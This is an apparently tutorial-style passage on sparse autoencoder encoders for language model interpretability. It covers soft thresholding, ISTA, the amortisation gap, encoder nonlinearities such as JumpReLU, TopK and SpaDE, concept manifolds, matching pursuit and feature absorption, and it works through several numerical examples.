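Soft thresholding is the difference of two ReLUs, ReLU(d·x − λ/2) − ReLU(−d·x − λ/2), so one signed latent is equivalent to two non-negative latents with opposite decoder vectors. *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016) uses the same split to rewrite any signed code as a non-negative one with twice as many decoder vectors. A ReLU autoencoder therefore needs two latents for a feature whose strength can take both signs, but only one if the strength is never negative, as in most toy models of SAEs.

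### Several latents

With several unit-length decoder vectors, the loss on one input is

‖x‖² + Σ_i [z_i² − 2z_i(d_i·x) + λz_i] + Σ_{i≠j} z_i z_j (d_i·d_j).

Only the last sum couples the codes of different latents. If the decoder vectors are perpendicular, this sum is zero, and we can minimise each latent's bracket separately. The rectified projection with bias −λ/2 is then exact for every latent. But an SAE usually has more latents than dimensions, so its decoder vectors can't all be perpendicular.

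When decoder vectors overlap, minimising over one code with the others held fixed gives

z_i = max(0, d_i·r_i − λ/2),

where r_i is x minus the contributions of all the other latents. The best code is thus still a rectified projection, but of what the other latents leave unexplained. Since each code depends on the others, a single pass through one linear layer and a ReLU generally can't compute them.

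*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the same restriction by treating the encoder as the solution of its own optimisation problem. ReLU returns the non-negative vector closest to its input. Expanding the squares shows that a tied encoder with bias −λ/2 minimises the SAE's loss with ‖Dz‖² replaced by ‖z‖², where the columns of D are the decoder vectors and z is the vector of codes. These two terms are equal for every z only if the decoder vectors are perpendicular and have unit norm. Unit norm alone guarantees equality only for codes with a single active latent.

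### Iterative soft thresholding

The standard search method in sparse coding is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, ISTA, which minimises the true loss for each input. For non-negative codes, it repeats the update

z ← max(0, z + s·Dᵀ(x − Dz) − sλ/2).

The residual x − Dz is the part of the input that the current codes do not reconstruct. The algorithm projects it onto every decoder vector and adds s times the result to the codes. It then subtracts sλ/2 from each code and sets negative codes to zero. Evtimova and LeCun call these the gradient step and the shrinkage step.

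*Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding* (2012) sets the step size s to 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. L grows as the decoder vectors overlap more, so the steps have to be smaller. When the dictionary (the set of decoder vectors) is fixed, the loss is convex in the codes, so ISTA always reaches the lowest loss with a suitable step size. FISTA is a faster version that adds momentum.

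If the search starts from z = 0 with s = 1, its first update gives max(0, Dᵀx − λ/2), which is the tied rectified projection. A smaller s scales these codes by s but doesn't change which latents fire. *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* (2014) therefore describes one-pass soft thresholding as a coarse approximation to non-negative sparse coding.

The later updates correct for overlap. *SC-VAE* (2023) writes ISTA with a "mutual inhibition matrix", I − sDᵀD, which multiplies the previous codes. Its entry for latents i and j is −s(d_i·d_j), so an active latent lowers the codes of latents that point in similar directions and raises those of latents that point away from it. The one-pass encoder has no such term. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that ISTA amounts to running a one-layer recurrent network. Learned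 ISTA (LISTA) uses a fixed number of updates as the layers of a network and trains their matrices.

### Two overlapping directions

The earlier decoder vectors, d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8), show how the encoders differ. Suppose these are also the true features, and the input is x = d_1. The correct codes are then 1 for d_1 and 0 for d_2. The table uses λ = 0.2 for sparse coding.

| Encoder | Codes | Reconstruction | Squared error |
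|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, no bias | (1, 0.6) | (1.36, 0.48) | 0.36 |
| Tied, bias −0.6 on both latents | (0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 0.36 |
| Untied, e_1 = (1, −0.75), e_2 = (0, 1.25) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Sparse coding | (0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.01 |

The bias removes the false code but cuts the true one to 0.4, so the squared error stays the same. It also fails to remove the false code when the input is strong enough. For the input 2d_1, the tied encoder with the bias gives a true code of 1.4 and a false code of 0.6.

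The untied encoder recovers the codes of every non-negative combination of the two features. Its vector e_1 points along the part of d_1 perpendicular to d_2, so the second feature has no effect on the first code. Likewise, e_2 points along the part of d_2 perpendicular to d_1, so the first feature has no effect on the second code. Each encoder vector has a cosine of 0.8 with its decoder vector.

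Encoder and decoder directions can therefore differ even in a correct solution. In an invited comment published with *Towards Monosemanticity*, Neel Nanda reported a median cosine of only 0.5 between the two directions in an SAE he had trained on a one-layer language model. He gave the same explanation, that the encoder vector has to detect a feature while avoiding interference from similar ones, whereas the decoder vector only has to represent it. With only two latents, an encoder-decoder cosine of 0.5 would require the two decoder vectors to have a cosine of about 0.87 with each other, but in an SAE with thousands of latents, many smaller overlaps can together have the same effect.

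Cancelling interference amplifies random noise in the input. The encoder vectors in the example have length 1.25, so they amplify this noise by 25% compared with a tied encoder. For true features with a cosine of 0.95, the vectors would need a length of about 3.2.

For any λ between 0 and 2, sparse coding gives (1 − λ/2, 0) for this input. With λ = 0.2, ISTA with s = 1 produces second codes of 0.5, 0, 0.14, 0 and 0.01 before settling at 0, while the first code settles at 0.9. This solution is less accurate than the untied encoder's, but its loss is lower, 0.19 against 0.20, because its smaller code has a smaller L1 penalty. Training an SAE on this loss would also move the untied encoder away from the exact codes.

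Shrinkage also depends on overlap. The best codes fall short by λ/3.2 each when both features are strongly present, but by λ/2 when only one is. A fixed bias can't produce both amounts, so an untied encoder can't minimise the L1 loss on every input, even with only two latents in two dimensions, although it can recover the true codes exactly.

### More latents than dimensions

The untied encoder worked because e_i·d_i was 1 for each latent i and e_i·d_j was 0 for every other latent j. If E has the encoder vectors as rows and D has the decoder vectors as columns, this condition is ED = I. With N latents in M dimensions, the rank of ED (its number of linearly independent rows) is at most M, but the identity matrix I has rank N, so no such encoder exists when N is larger than M.

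ReLU relaxes the condition slightly, because latent i stays at zero when feature j occurs alone even if e_i·d_j is negative. This is why three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, were recoverable one at a time. But if two of them are present at strength 1, each lowers the other's projection by 0.5, so a tied encoder gives codes of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Sparse coding gives 1 − λ, 1 − λ and 0, which approaches the correct codes of 1, 1 and 0 as λ shrinks.

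A one-pass encoder makes more errors when the space is more crowded, even if no two directions overlap much. A toy model the size of SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active at once. This example assumes that the directions are random and independent, all strengths are 1, and the encoder is tied to the true features. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.036, and 34 such overlaps add up to interference with a standard deviation of about 0.21 on each silent latent. With a bias of −0.6, the encoder detects about 97% of the active features, but about 35 silent latents also fire, roughly as many as there are active features. With a bias of −0.8, only about one silent latent fires, but the encoder misses about 17% of the active features.

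### The amortisation gap

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, turn the rank argument into a theorem. They prove that an encoder with one linear layer and a nonlinearity can't recover all sparse codes, even under conditions where compressed sensing guarantees that a suitable search can recover them. The theorem applies to N features in M dimensions, with M smaller than N and at most K features active at once, where K is at least 2. It also assumes that M is at least K log(N/K) and that the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, which means that it roughly preserves the length of every sparse code, so two different sparse codes can't produce nearly the same activation. For codes with one active feature, this property requires each feature's vector to have a length close to one.

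For non-negative codes, the proof runs as follows:

1. When feature i occurs alone at strength 1, its latent must give a code of 1.
2. When features i and j occur together at strength 1, latent i must still give 1, so e_i·d_j has to be zero.
3. This holds for every pair, so ED has zeros everywhere off the diagonal and non-zero entries on it. Its rank is then N, which is impossible.

O'Neill and colleagues prove the version without biases and add that it generalises. The steps above also allow for biases. Latent i must stay inactive when feature j occurs alone, so its bias must be zero or negative. This makes e_i·d_i at least 1, so the diagonal is still non-zero. The argument fails when K = 1, because features then never occur together and there is no condition on pairs.

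The theorem establishes only that the encoder fails on some inputs. It does not give the size or frequency of the errors, and an encoder can break the theorem's conditions on rare combinations while doing well on typical data. O'Neill and colleagues make this point when they reconcile the theorem with earlier proofs that ReLU autoencoders recover codes with high probability.

They measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 active features per sample. Their score matches each true feature to one latent and averages the absolute correlations between true strengths and codes. They tested three situations:

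- When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. With 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active, the difference was slightly larger.
- When they supplied only the true dictionary, encoders with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder. A search that started from the SAE's codes scored highest.
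- When each method had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, from 1,024 training samples, sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the others. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a hidden-layer network made little difference to the codes, though it improved the dictionary by about 10%.

The advantage of sparse coding held for nearly all tested combinations of N and M, and was largest where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible.

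Part of this advantage may come from the sign of the codes. O'Neill and colleagues describe the true strengths as draws from a standard normal distribution, so half are negative, and their sparse coding objective allows negative codes. A ReLU latent can represent only the positive half. With 3 of 16 features active, this limits its correlation with the true strength to about 0.73, even if inference is otherwise perfect. The hidden-layer encoders also end in a ReLU, so this limit doesn't explain why they outperform the SAE encoder. That result is therefore cleaner evidence that one linear layer is too weak.

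Adding biases also made no significant difference to the SAE, whereas Bricken and colleagues had found biases important in toy models. This may be because many strengths drawn from a normal distribution are close to zero, so a threshold high enough to remove interference would also remove many real activations. In a toy model where every active feature has strength 1, a threshold separates interference from real activations much better.

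*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by Klindt, instead attributes SAE failures largely to the decoder. It used feature strengths between 0 and 1, which removes the problem of sign. FISTA with the true dictionary scored at least 0.95 on the same kind of correlation measure for up to 10,000 features. But replacing only a trained SAE's encoder with FISTA barely improved recovery, because many of the learned decoder vectors pointed in the wrong directions, which better inference can't correct.

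The simple encoder could still be at fault, because it was replaced only after training. The encoder's codes determine the decoder's gradients, so poor codes could have led the decoder to learn the wrong directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues have some evidence for this. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and 10 active, the score of a method that used FISTA throughout training rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 samples, while SAEs did not catch up with any amount of data. The same method failed at larger sizes, scoring about 0.3 for 10,000 features, so iterative inference during training is not sufficient either.

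### Whether the encoder should be simple

A weak encoder may be an advantage if the goal is to find the features that a network itself uses. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs over iterative methods partly because SAEs scale to billions of samples, and partly because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that are present in the activations but that the network can't access. An SAE encoder has nearly the same form as the first half of an MLP layer in a language model, a linear map followed by a nonlinearity, so it should be able to read out roughly the same features as the next such layer.

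There is room for a large difference between the two. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a million concepts with 100 active at once. Nonlinear methods such as sparse coding need about 920 dimensions to recover them, and a purely linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical language model has a width of around 4,096, so its activations could contain concepts that a search would find and a linear readout would miss. (The figure for linear readouts doesn't include a ReLU, so it overstates the weakness of an SAE encoder somewhat.)

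O'Neill and colleagues consider the restriction to one layer too strict, because a transformer builds its representations over many attention and MLP layers and can also use several layers to extract a concept that no single layer could. To test whether stronger encoders produce unnatural features, they trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on layer 9 of the language model GPT-2 Small. One had a standard SAE encoder, one had an encoder with a hidden layer, and one used sparse coding. GPT-4o described 500 latents from each dictionary, and a second instance used each description to predict which examples would activate the latent. The median F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.83 for the hidden-layer encoder and about 0.6 for the other two.

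This is good evidence that a stronger encoder need not make latents harder to describe. It doesn't settle Bricken and colleagues' objection, because a latent can have a clear description even if GPT-2 doesn't use the corresponding feature. Testing whether GPT-2 uses it would require changing the feature in the network and observing the effect on later layers. The sparse coding result is also hard to interpret. Sparse coding had the strongest inference of the three methods but scored no better than the SAE, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to training that they had not optimised for this scale.

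## Other encoder nonlinearities and what each assumes about concepts

A ReLU encoder uses one number both to detect a feature and to estimate its strength, so a bias that blocks weak interference also lowers every genuine code. Most SAE encoders adopted since 2024 separate the two tasks. Each applies a different rule to turn the pre-activations u_i = e_i·x + b_i into codes.

### One vector, several rules

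Suppose four latents have the pre-activations (3, 1.2, 0.4, −1) on some input, and the 0.4 is interference from another feature.

| Encoder | Rule | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, u_i) | (3, 1.2, 0.4, 0) |
| ReLU, biases lowered by 0.5 | max(0, u_i − 0.5) | (2.5, 0.7, 0, 0) |
| Gated, gate values (2.5, 0.7, −0.1, −1.5) | max(0, u_i) if the gate value is positive, otherwise 0 | (3, 1.2, 0, 0) |
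| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | u_i if u_i > 0.5, otherwise 0 | (3, 1.2, 0, 0) |
| TopK, k = 2 | keep the two largest values | (3, 1.2, 0, 0) |
| BatchTopK, k = 2, batch of two inputs | keep the four largest values in the batch | (3, 0, 0, 0) |

Lowering the biases removes the interference but costs each remaining code 0.5. The other encoders remove it without changing the values they keep.

A gated encoder computes a second number for each latent, the gate value. Its sign determines whether the latent fires, and u_i determines how strongly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues let the two numbers share an encoder direction and differ only in scale and bias, which adds two parameters per latent. The gate value is then positive exactly when u_i exceeds some threshold, so the encoder computes the same function as JumpReLU, provided the threshold isn't negative. Giving the gate its own direction made the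 encoder more flexible but slightly worsened the results.

An L0 penalty justifies JumpReLU in the same way that an L1 penalty justifies ReLU. For one latent with a unit-length decoder vector d and a positive p = d·x, setting the code to p lowers the squared error by p². The L0 penalty adds the same amount λ to the loss whenever the latent fires, however large the code is, so firing lowers the loss only when p² is greater than λ. The best code is therefore p when p exceeds √λ and 0 otherwise, which means the penalty sets the threshold but doesn't change the estimated strength.

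TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations for each input instead of comparing each one with a threshold, so every input gets the same number of active latents however many features it contains. BatchTopK ranks all the values in a batch together, so the number can vary between inputs. In the table, the second input has the pre-activations (1.5, 2, 1.3, −0.5), so the four largest values in the batch are 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.3. The second input keeps three values and the first keeps one. If the second input's 1.3 had been below 1.2, the first input would have kept its 1.2 as well.

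Codes that depend on unrelated inputs are awkward to interpret, so *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) switches to JumpReLU after training. All latents share one threshold, which is the smallest nonzero code in each batch, averaged over batches. Each code then depends on the input through a single dot product, as in a rectified projection, but it jumps from zero to the threshold instead of rising continuously.

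In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train JumpReLU SAEs with straight-through estimators, which keep the jump when computing codes but use an approximate slope when computing gradients. This method lets them penalise L0 directly.

For gated encoders, the L1 penalty applies to the positive gate values. The loss also includes a second reconstruction, made from these gate values with a frozen copy of the decoder, so that training still favours opening the gate when a feature is present. For a single feature of strength s, the best gate value is s − λ/2, just as for a ReLU code. But only the sign of this value affects the output, so the code can equal s. This makes the encoder a JumpReLU with threshold λ/2. The second reconstruction adds 50% to the compute for each training step. Letting it update the decoder as well reduced performance.

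### How much the codes shrank

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage with the ratio

γ = (average of ‖x̂‖²) / (average of x̂·x).

Dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the lowest squared error that any single rescaling can reach. A value of 1 means no overall bias, and a value below 1 means shrinkage. In the one-latent example where the correct code is 1 and the trained code is 1/2, γ is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. Comparing the lengths of reconstructions and inputs would exaggerate the shrinkage, because even an unbiased SAE's reconstructions have a smaller mean squared length than its inputs unless it reconstructs them perfectly.

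On the neuron activations of a one-layer language model, γ was below 1 for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, and fell as λ rose. It stayed close to 1 for gated SAEs. The pattern was the same for Pythia-2.8B, a larger model.

Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage in another way. They held an SAE's decoder and its set of active latents fixed, then searched for the non-negative codes with the lowest squared error. The search raised the codes of ReLU SAEs on average. For TopK SAEs, the adjustments were smaller and had no consistent direction.

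The simplest remedy is to rescale each latent after training, as Wright and Sharkey proposed, but correcting the codes recovers little of the lost performance. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze an L1-trained SAE and learned a new scale and shift for each latent, shrinkage disappeared, yet most of the performance gap to gated SAEs remained. Gao and colleagues also found improved codes, which closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. The L1 penalty therefore does more than shrink the codes. It also seems to worsen the learned directions and the choice of active latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may instead come from the many very weak codes that ReLU SAEs tend to have, which raise L0 but contribute little. A simple pruning step might remove them.

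At many sites tested, gated SAEs needed half as many active latents for comparable reconstruction. Human raters who did not know which SAE a latent came from scored gated latents 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, but the 90% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.26.

Other 2024 comparisons favoured different encoders. Gao and colleagues found that TopK matched gated SAEs closely in reconstruction error and better preserved the language model's predictions. *Jumping Ahead* reported more faithful reconstructions from JumpReLU than from TopK or gated SAEs on the model Gemma 2 9B. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* reported lower reconstruction error for BatchTopK than for TopK or JumpReLU. In the same comparison, BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions better than JumpReLU only at k = 16.

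### Large and small inputs

Another proposed remedy for shrinkage is to normalise the inputs. The argument is that with unit-length decoder vectors, longer inputs need larger codes, so their L1 penalty is larger and they should shrink more.

The penalty does grow with the input, but the squared error grows faster. Multiplying an input and its codes by a multiplies the penalty by a and the squared error by a². The loss becomes

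a²[‖x − x̂‖² + (λ/a)(z_1 + z_2 + …)],

so enlarging the input has the same effect as dividing λ by a. Larger inputs therefore lose a smaller share of their strength, as the one-latent formula also implied.

Normalisation is still useful for controlling sparsity. Activations in some layers of a language model are much longer than in others, so the same λ penalises some layers more strongly than others. Dividing each layer's activations by a constant for that layer removes this difference. Dividing each input by its own length also equalises the penalty within a layer, but discards the length unless the SAE restores it after decoding. JumpReLU has the same problem because its thresholds don't scale with the input. TopK without biases selects the same latents regardless of the input's length.

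### Encoders in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies use several of these encoders. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses JumpReLU with an L0 penalty, and *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) uses TopK. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK during training and a fixed threshold afterwards.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) combines BatchTopK with unit-length decoder vectors, renormalised after every step. Its loss has no L1 penalty, so the unit-length constraint mainly affects which codes BatchTopK keeps.

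Researchers still use the ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty for comparisons and theory. A toy analysis based on it describes many current SAEs only approximately, even when every decoder vector has length one.

### Nonlinearities as projections

Hindupur and colleagues use the geometry of these rules to explain which concepts an SAE can isolate. They treat a nonlinearity as an orthogonal projection, which replaces the vector of pre-activations with the closest vector in a set. The set contains all non-negative vectors for ReLU, and only those with at most k non-zero entries for TopK. In the earlier example with k = 2, keeping 3 and 1.2 gives a vector whose squared distance from the original is 0.4² + 1² = 1.16, the smallest possible for this set.

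JumpReLU is not a projection onto one set, but a sum of two projections:

ReLU(u − θ) + θ·H(u − θ).

The step function H gives 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. Adding ½ to each entry of its input and rounding to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives the same result. For u = 1.2 and θ = 0.5, the two terms are u − θ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, which add up to u.

Each encoder nonlinearity gives a latent a particular receptive field, the set of inputs on which it fires. For a latent to stand for a single concept, its receptive field must contain that concept's inputs and exclude the others.

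| Encoder | Receptive field | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary | concepts that a flat boundary separates from all others |
| TopK | a union of pyramid-shaped regions | concepts that differ in angle and have the same number of dimensions |

In a TopK encoder without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies every pre-activation by that number, so their ranking stays the same. The region where a latent fires is therefore made up of whole rays from the origin, and the encoder can't separate concepts that differ only in length, though it can separate concepts by angle.

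The comparison did not include BatchTopK. After training, BatchTopK becomes JumpReLU, so its receptive fields are half-spaces and the number of active latents can vary between inputs.

### Two toy tests

In their first experiment, Hindupur and colleagues tested SAEs on concepts that a flat boundary can't separate. They generated six round clusters in a plane, each with one million points, and treated each cluster as a concept. The cluster centres were 60 degrees apart and alternated between distances of 1 and 3 from the origin. The SAEs had 128 latents.

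The three outer centres form a triangle whose sides are 1.5 from the origin, so the inner centres lie inside it. Any half-plane that contains an inner cluster also contains at least one outer cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents with an F1 score of 1 for an outer cluster, but none of their latents scored above 0.5 for an inner cluster.

A latent that points directly at an inner cluster also fires on the two neighbouring outer clusters. It fires on every point in the inner cluster, but these make up only a third of the points it fires on, so its F1 score is 0.5. Tilting the boundary can exclude one neighbour and raise the score to about 0.67. The geometry therefore rules out a perfect latent, but the observed limit of 0.5 also depends on the solution training reached. TopK had middling scores for both inner and outer clusters.

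The second experiment tested concepts of unequal dimension. Five clusters in a 128-dimensional space had the same total variance but varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The SAEs had 512 latents. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, which happened at k = 8 for the six-dimensional cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for clusters with more dimensions, and explained at least 80% of the variance for nearly all clusters and settings.

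In both experiments, each input belongs to exactly one concept, whereas the usual toy model adds several features together. Hindupur and colleagues expect their arguments about receptive fields to hold when concepts overlap, but their experiments do not test this.

### An encoder based on distances

They also designed an encoder for both properties, the Sparsemax Distance Encoder (SpaDE). Each latent has a prototype w_i, a point in activation space instead of a direction. The encoder computes the scores −λ‖x − w_i‖², where λ is a learned scale, and projects the vector of scores onto the set of non-negative vectors whose entries sum to 1. This projection, called sparsemax, subtracts the same number τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero, with τ set so that the resulting codes sum to 1. If λ is 1 and the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.2, 0.6 and 3, then τ is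 −0.9 and the codes are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

SpaDE is closer to a ReLU encoder than its definition suggests. Expanding the square gives

−λ‖x − w_i‖² = 2λ(w_i·x) − λ‖w_i‖² − λ‖x‖².

The last term is the same for every latent, so it shifts all the scores equally and has no effect after sparsemax. The code is therefore

z_i = max(0, 2λ(w_i·x) − λ‖w_i‖² − τ(x)),

with −λ‖x‖² absorbed into τ(x). This is a rectified projection whose bias depends on the input through a threshold shared by all latents. Competition between latents, not the use of distances as such, separates it from an ordinary ReLU encoder.

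SpaDE also conflicts with the unit-norm constraint. Its codes add up to 1, so the reconstruction is a weighted average of the decoder vectors. If these are unit vectors, the reconstruction has length at most 1 and cannot reach the outer clusters without a bias or a further scale factor. The decoder vectors need to vary in length, just as the prototypes do.

In the toy tests, SpaDE had latents with an F1 score of 1 for both inner and outer clusters, and the number of active latents could follow the dimension of a cluster almost exactly. It also had the highest scores of the four encoders on image activations from the vision model DINOv2. SpaDE sometimes split one concept across several specialised latents.

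The sum-to-one rule suits clusters better than sums of features. With prototypes at (1, 0) and (0, 1), every point equidistant from them gets the code (0.5, 0.5). The inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2) therefore have the same reconstruction, even though both features are twice as strong in the second. SpaDE would need more prototypes to distinguish such combinations.

### Concepts that fill a curve or surface

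A concept may also vary continuously. For example, the days of the week can lie in order around a circle in activation space. Such a curve or surface is called a manifold.

A latent with a non-negative code can reconstruct only points on the ray along its decoder vector. Several latents can reconstruct the cone of all non-negative combinations of their decoder vectors. Constraining these vectors to unit length doesn't change the cone, because changing a vector's length leaves its ray unchanged.

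Two latents can reconstruct only the points in a wedge of the plane narrower than 180 degrees. Three latents with decoder vectors 120 degrees apart can reconstruct the whole plane, with at most two firing at once. If only one latent may fire at a time, m evenly spaced latents reconstruct points on the unit circle with an error of up to sin(π/m). Keeping this error below 0.1 takes 32 latents, each covering a short arc.

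Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes of this kind:

- *Capture*: the same small group of latents reconstructs every point of the manifold.
- *Shattering*: different latents fire on different parts, with little overlap.
- *Dilution*: many latents fire with overlapping ranges, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

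Suppose a manifold lies in a k-dimensional space, k decoder vectors span that space, and the SAE's reconstruction error is low. An idealised sparse search then provably captures the manifold if the absolute cosine between any two decoder vectors is always below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, k is 2, so the limit is 1/3.

Non-negative codes make this condition hard to use for a circle around the origin. Two decoder vectors can span the plane if codes can be negative, but non-negative codes require at least three. With exactly three, at least one gap between neighbouring vectors is 120 degrees or more, so some pair has an absolute cosine of at least 1/2. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't cover this solution, even though the three latents reconstruct the circle.

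To test the three outcomes, Bhalla and colleagues built a toy model with 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions. The manifolds were six variants of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each input was a sum of points from a few manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents for a range of k, then measured how well a small group of latents could reconstruct each manifold. Capture was best near k = 4. Smaller values of k led to shattering, and larger values led to dilution.

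They then trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, along with Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size. On average, reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions of the manifold, a pattern they call dilution. For calendar years, many latents fired on years with the same last digit, while others indicated the decade. The average covers several encoders and manifolds, so a particular encoder could still capture a particular manifold well.

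Latents that share a manifold need not have similar decoder vectors, which may even be nearly perpendicular if they span the manifold's space. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped latents by whether they tended to fire together or separately, after accounting for how often each fired. This recovered the known groups for colours, days and temperatures better than cosine similarity, though the test used only three latents per manifold. The method also found a group related to measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

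### Detecting, separating and approximating a concept

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as a set of inputs instead of a direction. They compare this set with the region where one latent fires, or where all latents in a chosen group fire together. Learning a concept can then mean three things:

- *Detection*: the group fires on every example of the concept, apart from a set of probability zero. It may also fire on other inputs.
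- *Separation*: the group fires on every example and on no other input in the data.
- *Approximation*: the group's firing region closely matches the concept across the whole activation space, including places where the data have no examples.

A latent that fires on every input detects every concept, but it doesn't separate any concept from the rest of the data unless that concept includes all the data. Even when a latent does separate a concept, the boundary around that concept's inputs can enclose large empty regions, where new inputs would wrongly activate the latent.

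Whether ReLU latents can separate a concept depends on convex hulls. The convex hull of a set is the smallest region that contains the set and the straight line segment between any two points in the region. For a finite dataset, one latent can separate a concept exactly when the concept's hull does not meet the hull of all other points. A group of latents can do so exactly when the concept's hull contains no other points.

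If Hindupur and colleagues' six clusters do not overlap, the inner clusters fail the first condition but meet the second. No single ReLU latent can isolate an inner cluster, but several latents can enclose it with flat boundaries. A ring around another concept fails both conditions because its convex hull includes the concept in the middle, so no group of ReLU latents that fire together can isolate the ring, however many latents the SAE has.

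More boundaries also improve approximation. For a smooth convex concept in r dimensions, the excess error is at most a constant times m^(−2/(r−1)), where m is the number of latents in a well-chosen group. Doubling m cuts this bound to a quarter of its value in two dimensions, but only to half in three.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well SAEs separate two-dimensional clusters. For a cluster surrounded by others, the F1 score of a ReLU SAE rose from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven. The score of a TopK SAE rose from 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three. But one ReLU SAE needed three latents to raise its score from 0.475 to 0.996 on a cluster that a single flat boundary could separate. An SAE can therefore need several latents because it was poorly trained, and not only because of the concept's shape.

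The tests also covered ten image classes and five review ratings. With ReLU, 13 of these 15 concepts scored best with a group of latents. Across both encoders, 12 of the 15 scored best with a single TopK latent. TopK latents compete to fire, so the region of inputs where one fires can have several boundaries, which isn't possible for a single ReLU latent. Such a TopK latent may look simple to an interpreter even though its firing depends on many others.

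These definitions require every latent in a group to fire, so they fit a shattered manifold poorly. If separate latents cover separate arcs of a circle, no latent fires on the whole concept, and the latents never all fire at once. A rule that counts the concept as present when any of the latents fires would describe this case better.

### Choosing latents one at a time

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK compute all their pre-activations before choosing any latent. Matching pursuit chooses them in sequence. With unit-length decoder vectors and non-negative codes, it works as follows:

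1. Start with the whole input as the residual.
2. Find the decoder vector with the largest positive dot product with the residual.
3. Add that dot product to the latent's code, and subtract the corresponding contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, or until no dot product is positive.

Bhalla and colleagues cite *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), by Costa and co-authors, which extracts sparse representations with this method.

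In the second step, the squared error falls by the square of the dot product only if the decoder vector has unit length. Without that constraint, a longer vector could be selected without explaining more of the input.

The earlier directions d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8) show the effect of selecting directions one at a time. For x = 2d_1, matching pursuit gives d_1 a code of 2, which leaves a residual of zero, so d_2 stays inactive. The tied encoder without biases wrongly gave d_2 a nonzero code.

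Matching pursuit's sequential steps do not remove all interference. For x = 2d_1 + d_2 = (2.6, 0.8), the first dot products are 2.6 and 2.2, so d_1 gets a code of 2.6 instead of 2. The residual is then (0, 0.8), which gives d_2 a code of 0.64 instead of 1. No positive dot product remains, so the process stops with a squared error of 0.23. The tied encoder gives codes of 2.6 and 2.2, with a much larger squared error of about 2.66. Matching pursuit still has some error because its first step assigns part of the second feature to d_1, and later non-negative steps cannot correct this.

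## Feature absorption and composed features

An SAE can reconstruct its inputs exactly and still learn latents that match no single concept. In feature absorption, a latent for a general concept fails to fire on some examples of that concept because the decoder vector of a more specific latent already includes the general concept's direction. *A is for Absorption* found an example in an SAE trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fires on most words that start with S but not on "short". A latent for "short" fires instead, and its decoder vector contains a small part of the "starts with S" direction.

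The encoder nonlinearity determines whether absorption is possible, and the lengths of the decoder vectors determine how much absorption reduces the L1 penalty.

### A parent and a child

The toy model in *A is for Absorption* has four perpendicular features of length 1 in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1 when it fires. The first feature, f_1, fires on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. An SAE with four latents trains on 100 million inputs with an L1 coefficient of 0.00003. When the features fire independently, each latent matches one feature in both its encoder and decoder.

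The experimenters then changed one thing. The second feature, f_2, could now fire only when f_1 did, though still on 5% of inputs. This makes f_1 a parent and f_2 its child, like "animal" and "dog". The latents for the two unrelated features stayed correct, but the other two changed:

| Latent | Fires on | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | f_1 without f_2 | f_1 |
| Child's latent | f_2 | f_1 + f_2 |

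When both features are present, only the child's latent fires, and the reconstruction is still accurate. The parent latent's decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 1 with the true feature, so the latent would get a perfect score on a metric based on decoder vectors. But it does not fire when the child is present, which is the case in a fifth of the parent's occurrences.

### The δ-absorption proof

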